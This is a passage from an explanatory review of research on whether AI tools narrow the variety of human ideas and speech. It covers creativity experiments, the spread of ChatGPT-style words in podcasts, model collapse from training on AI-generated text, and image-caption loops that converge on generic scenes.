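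If people copy the tool's output, varying the models and personas behind it should increase variety much more than urging people to be creative, and it requires no extra effort from them. The effect of this approach on quality needs more testing. Rewarding originality suits work that people already edit heavily, such as student essays, but it recovers only part of the lost variety and may slightly lower technical quality.

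In this experiment, more people accepted ideas than finished answers. With 50 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that people insist on the tool that saves them the most effort.

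## Whether the narrowing outlasts AI use

A better tool or a bonus for originality can help only while people are working with AI. The narrowing could continue afterward if people keep habits they learned from a chatbot when they work without it, or if they pick up its language and pass it on to people who never use it. It could also continue if developers train new models on text that AI has already made more uniform.

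### Habits carried into unaided work

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 university students for about a month. On day 1, everyone did two creative tasks alone. In one, they had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the other, they worked on a product problem, such as thinking of new functions for virtual reality glasses. For the next five days, 31 randomly chosen students did similar tasks with ChatGPT, while the other 30 kept working alone. Everyone worked alone again on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge without AI.

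The students with ChatGPT had more creative ideas while using it, but by day 7 they did no better than the others. Some of the similarity between their answers remained, however. The table shows the average cosine similarity of answers within each group on the unusual-uses task.

| | Always worked alone | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 1, without AI** | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| **Days 2–6, average** | 0.37 | 0.51 |
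| **Day 7, without AI** | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| **Day 30, without AI** | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On day 30, the gap between the groups was a little less than half as large as when one group was using ChatGPT. This is the most direct evidence that narrowing can last for weeks, but there are several reasons for caution.

The gap between the groups was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, although it should shrink over time if the habit is fading. The task used a different object each day, and the similarity of the unaided group's answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 across days, so the objects may explain some of the change. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the two groups' answers covered equal areas on day 7, but the former ChatGPT users' answers covered about a third less area on day 30. Students could also use ChatGPT on their own between the two tests, so the day 30 result may partly reflect recent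 use.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the former ChatGPT users gave "AI-like responses", but they measured how similar the students' responses were to one another, not to ChatGPT's. Students who had relied on a chatbot for five days might instead have put less effort into the sponge task and given more obvious answers. The preprint's results for novelty on day 30 are also inconsistent, with no significant difference between the groups in the text but a significant one in a table. The study had about 30 people per group, so it needs a larger replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

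A larger experiment found an after-effect from one kind of AI help but not from another. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people on Prolific to list creative uses for three objects, such as a tire or a shoe, with two minutes per object. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and others saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that prompts people to substitute, combine or adapt parts of a thing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

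In this last round, people who had seen strategies gave ideas that were more alike across the group, and less original on average, than people who had always worked alone. People who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear after-effect.

This is probably because a strategy works for any object, while an idea for using a tire is little help with a bottle. People who learned to ask "what could I combine this with?" can all keep asking it after they stop using the chatbot. People in the strategies group also tended to repeat themselves more between the aided and unaided rounds, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

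Kumar and colleagues detected no difference in variety between the groups while people still had AI help. The narrowing appeared only afterward, whereas Liu and colleagues found one that began during AI use and partly remained. A checklist from a teacher or a book might have had the same after-effect, but Kumar and colleagues did not test one. Their unaided round also came only about a minute after the last aided one, too soon to show a lasting habit.

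In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked 640 people to find a word that goes with three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had earlier received hints from GPT-4o scored about 11 percentage points lower when working alone than people who had received no help. This suggests that AI guidance can hurt later performance, but because each puzzle had only one right answer, the experiment can't show whether people's ideas became more alike.

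Whether people think of their own ideas before using AI may also affect their later work. Wong and colleagues had 196 university students improve a product, then invent one without AI. Students who had to think of their own ideas before asking ChatGPT to help develop them were more creative on the second task than those who had used ChatGPT freely and those who had worked alone. The free users mostly told ChatGPT to produce the solutions. The study shows that AI use need not weaken people's later unaided work, but it didn't measure similarity, so it doesn't show that thinking first preserves variety.

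De Rooij and Biskjaer, whose meta-analysis included only a few such follow-up tests, told Dolan that the evidence for a lasting effect was preliminary.

### AI's words in human speech

A word such as "delve" in an essay may have come straight from a chatbot, but in an unscripted conversation the speaker has to come up with it.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT favors, and later extended the study to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes that a program classified as spontaneous conversation. To identify these words, they had GPT models edit texts written by people and checked which words became more common.

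To estimate how often podcasters would have said a word without ChatGPT, the researchers combined other words that the models neither favored nor avoided, weighting them to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected from this comparison. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease.

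In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most became more common after its release, although the evidence was clear for only 13 of them. The researchers found no similar rise when they repeated the test with earlier, made-up release dates.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, also found more AI-style words in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare such talks in writing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that these words had become more common in unscripted science and technology podcasts. It warns that such podcasts are not typical of all speech, and that rural sermons, for instance, would probably show no change.

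A podcaster might pick up "delve" from a colleague or an article without using a chatbot. To test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change people's word choice, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a game in which an AI partner described pictures and they guessed which picture it was describing. For each person, the researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", the AI would always use. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the AI. They used the AI's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the AI's choice of words.

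The experiment is good evidence that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realizing it, but it can't show how long they keep them, because the final test came minutes later. In the podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common, but "delve" started to decline in mid-2024, much as it did in research papers, and fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. If speakers are avoiding the word because it sounds like AI, their avoidance is also a lasting effect of AI on speech.

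Even a permanent change in vocabulary doesn't necessarily make people's ideas more alike. Two podcasters can both use the word "delve" while discussing subjects as different as fishing quotas and medieval music. In the picture game, people used "mug" and "cup" for the same object, and either word gave the listener the same information about it.

A word that is gaining popularity can make vocabulary more varied at first. Suppose that when people mean "look into", 90 percent say "explore" and 10 percent say "delve". Two random speakers would choose the same word 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the share who say "delve" doubles to 20 percent, they would match only 68 percent of the time. Vocabulary would end up more uniform than it started only if more than 90 percent of people came to say "delve". Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words ChatGPT avoids, which suggests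 that speakers were mostly adding words rather than losing them.

The researchers ask whether associations and ways of thinking could spread unnoticed, as words can. That is possible, but counting words can't test it. A test would have to compare the arguments or examples that speakers use, much as other researchers have done with published writing and college admissions essays.

### New models trained on AI text

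In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models on text generated by earlier models can lead to model collapse, in which each new model produces a narrower range of text than the last. This differs from mode collapse, which can happen while training a single model.

The process works as follows:

1. A model trained on human text generates a limited number of new texts.
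2. Some rare words, facts or ideas fail to appear in them by chance.
3. A second model trains only on those texts, so it never learns what is missing.
4. The second model's own texts leave out more rare cases, and the next model learns from those.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times, never get a 2, and make a new die whose odds match those ten rolls. The new die can never land on 2, and neither can any die we make from its rolls. Such losses are common in small samples. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one number fails to appear about 73 percent of the time.

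We can also calculate how fast variety falls. If each new die copies the results of *n* rolls of the previous one, then on average:

**chance that two rolls differ after *t* rounds = original chance × (1 − 1/n)^t**

For a fair die, the original chance is 5/6, or 83 percent. With ten rolls per round, it falls to about 29 percent after ten rounds. With a thousand, it falls only to about 82.5 percent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that if the loop continues forever, eventually only one outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so common outcomes are the most likely to remain.

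Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so chance alone would narrow their output slowly, although very rare cases could still disappear. Models also don't copy their training text faithfully, which is a bigger problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes that a low temperature, or a rule that discards unlikely words, removes rare cases from the generated text. Unlike chance, this makes rare cases rarer every time. If each model trained on the previous one's output and produced a rare idea half as often as its training text did, an idea in 1 percent of human texts would be in about one text in 100,000 after ten rounds.

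*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that the losses could come earlier and be more severe for marginalized communities and languages with little training text, because they are already rare in the data. A model could still write fluent standard English long after losing much of what it had learned about one of these languages.

### Keeping human text in the mix

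The simplest version of the loop replaces all the old data in every round, but developers can keep the human text and add AI text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when data accumulated in this way. If developers start with one batch of human text and add an AI batch of the same size in each of nine rounds, human text shrinks to a tenth of the total, but the next model can still learn from the rare cases in it.

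According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on a growing pool of human and AI text can avoid collapse but still perform worse than one trained only on human text.

Another remedy is to add new human text in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents collapse too. Suppose again that an idea appears in 1 percent of human texts and that each model produces it half as often as its training text does. If a share *h* of each round's training text is new human writing, the idea's share *s* eventually settles where the human and AI contributions add up to the same total each time:

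**s = h × 1% + (1 − h) × s ÷ 2**

| New human text in each round | Eventual share of training text with the rare idea |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 0.67% |
| 100% | 1% |

In this example, even a small amount of human text keeps the idea from disappearing, but it stays much rarer than in human writing. A study can therefore correctly report that human data prevents collapse even though some variety is lost.

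Yakura and colleagues point out that this remedy is weaker if people adopt AI's language, because new human text is then no longer an independent source of variety. The concern is reasonable, but their evidence covers a small set of words. People who say "meticulous" more often can still write about their own towns, jobs and families, and that material would restore rare ideas to the training data.

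The danger to real models is still uncertain. According to a later analysis cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), severe collapse depends on strong assumptions, and collapse may be milder under realistic conditions. Developers also filter their data, and people choose which AI texts to publish. The growing similarity of newer models on some tests isn't good evidence of collapse, because their tuning and training examples changed as well. Patel and colleagues, who measured that similarity, say it is an open question whether the similarity is temporary or builds on itself.

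### Loops that narrow without retraining

A model can also lose variety by working repeatedly on its own output, even without further training. In January 2026, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau published an experiment in which one AI system drew a picture from a description, a second described the picture, and the first drew a new picture from that description.

*'Visual elevator music'* (Elgammal, 2026) describes a loop that began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. It ended with a formal room with no people and no sign of a crisis. According to the paper's abstract, which bikenaga quotes in a Hacker News comment, the researchers ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each, and the pictures converged on 12 main themes, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

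The pictures still converged with more randomness, longer starting descriptions or other combinations of models, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. In loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled down after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched abruptly to a different stock scene hundreds of rounds later. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training images, which reflect what people usually take pictures of.

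The experiment shows that AI systems can turn very different starting points into similar results without retraining. But the loop greatly magnifies any loss from a single round. If each round had a 95 percent chance of keeping any given detail of a scene, an average of 86 percent of the original details would remain after three rounds, but fewer than 1 percent would remain after 100.

Ordinary use also differs from the loop because the user remembers the request. Someone who asks for a picture of a worried prime minister can reject one that leaves him out, or ask again. In the loop, the next system sees only the latest picture or caption, so once the prime minister disappears, nothing brings him back. People also add new material between rounds, and most stop after a few.

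Some of the loss would probably occur without AI. Elgammal acknowledges that details disappear whenever anyone turns a picture into words or words into a picture. Groups of people taking turns to draw and describe would also eventually leave out the prime minister, though they might not all end up with lighthouses and palaces. Without a comparison with such groups, it is hard to tell how much of the convergence comes from AI and how much from repeatedly switching between pictures and words.

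Elgammal nevertheless concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening." The experiment doesn't support this, because it involved no people and measured no change in culture. Repeated loops also don't always reduce variety. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, which studies a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own text, notes that sentence variety can increase. The image loops are most relevant to automated systems that pass one model's output to another many times without anyone checking it against the original request.
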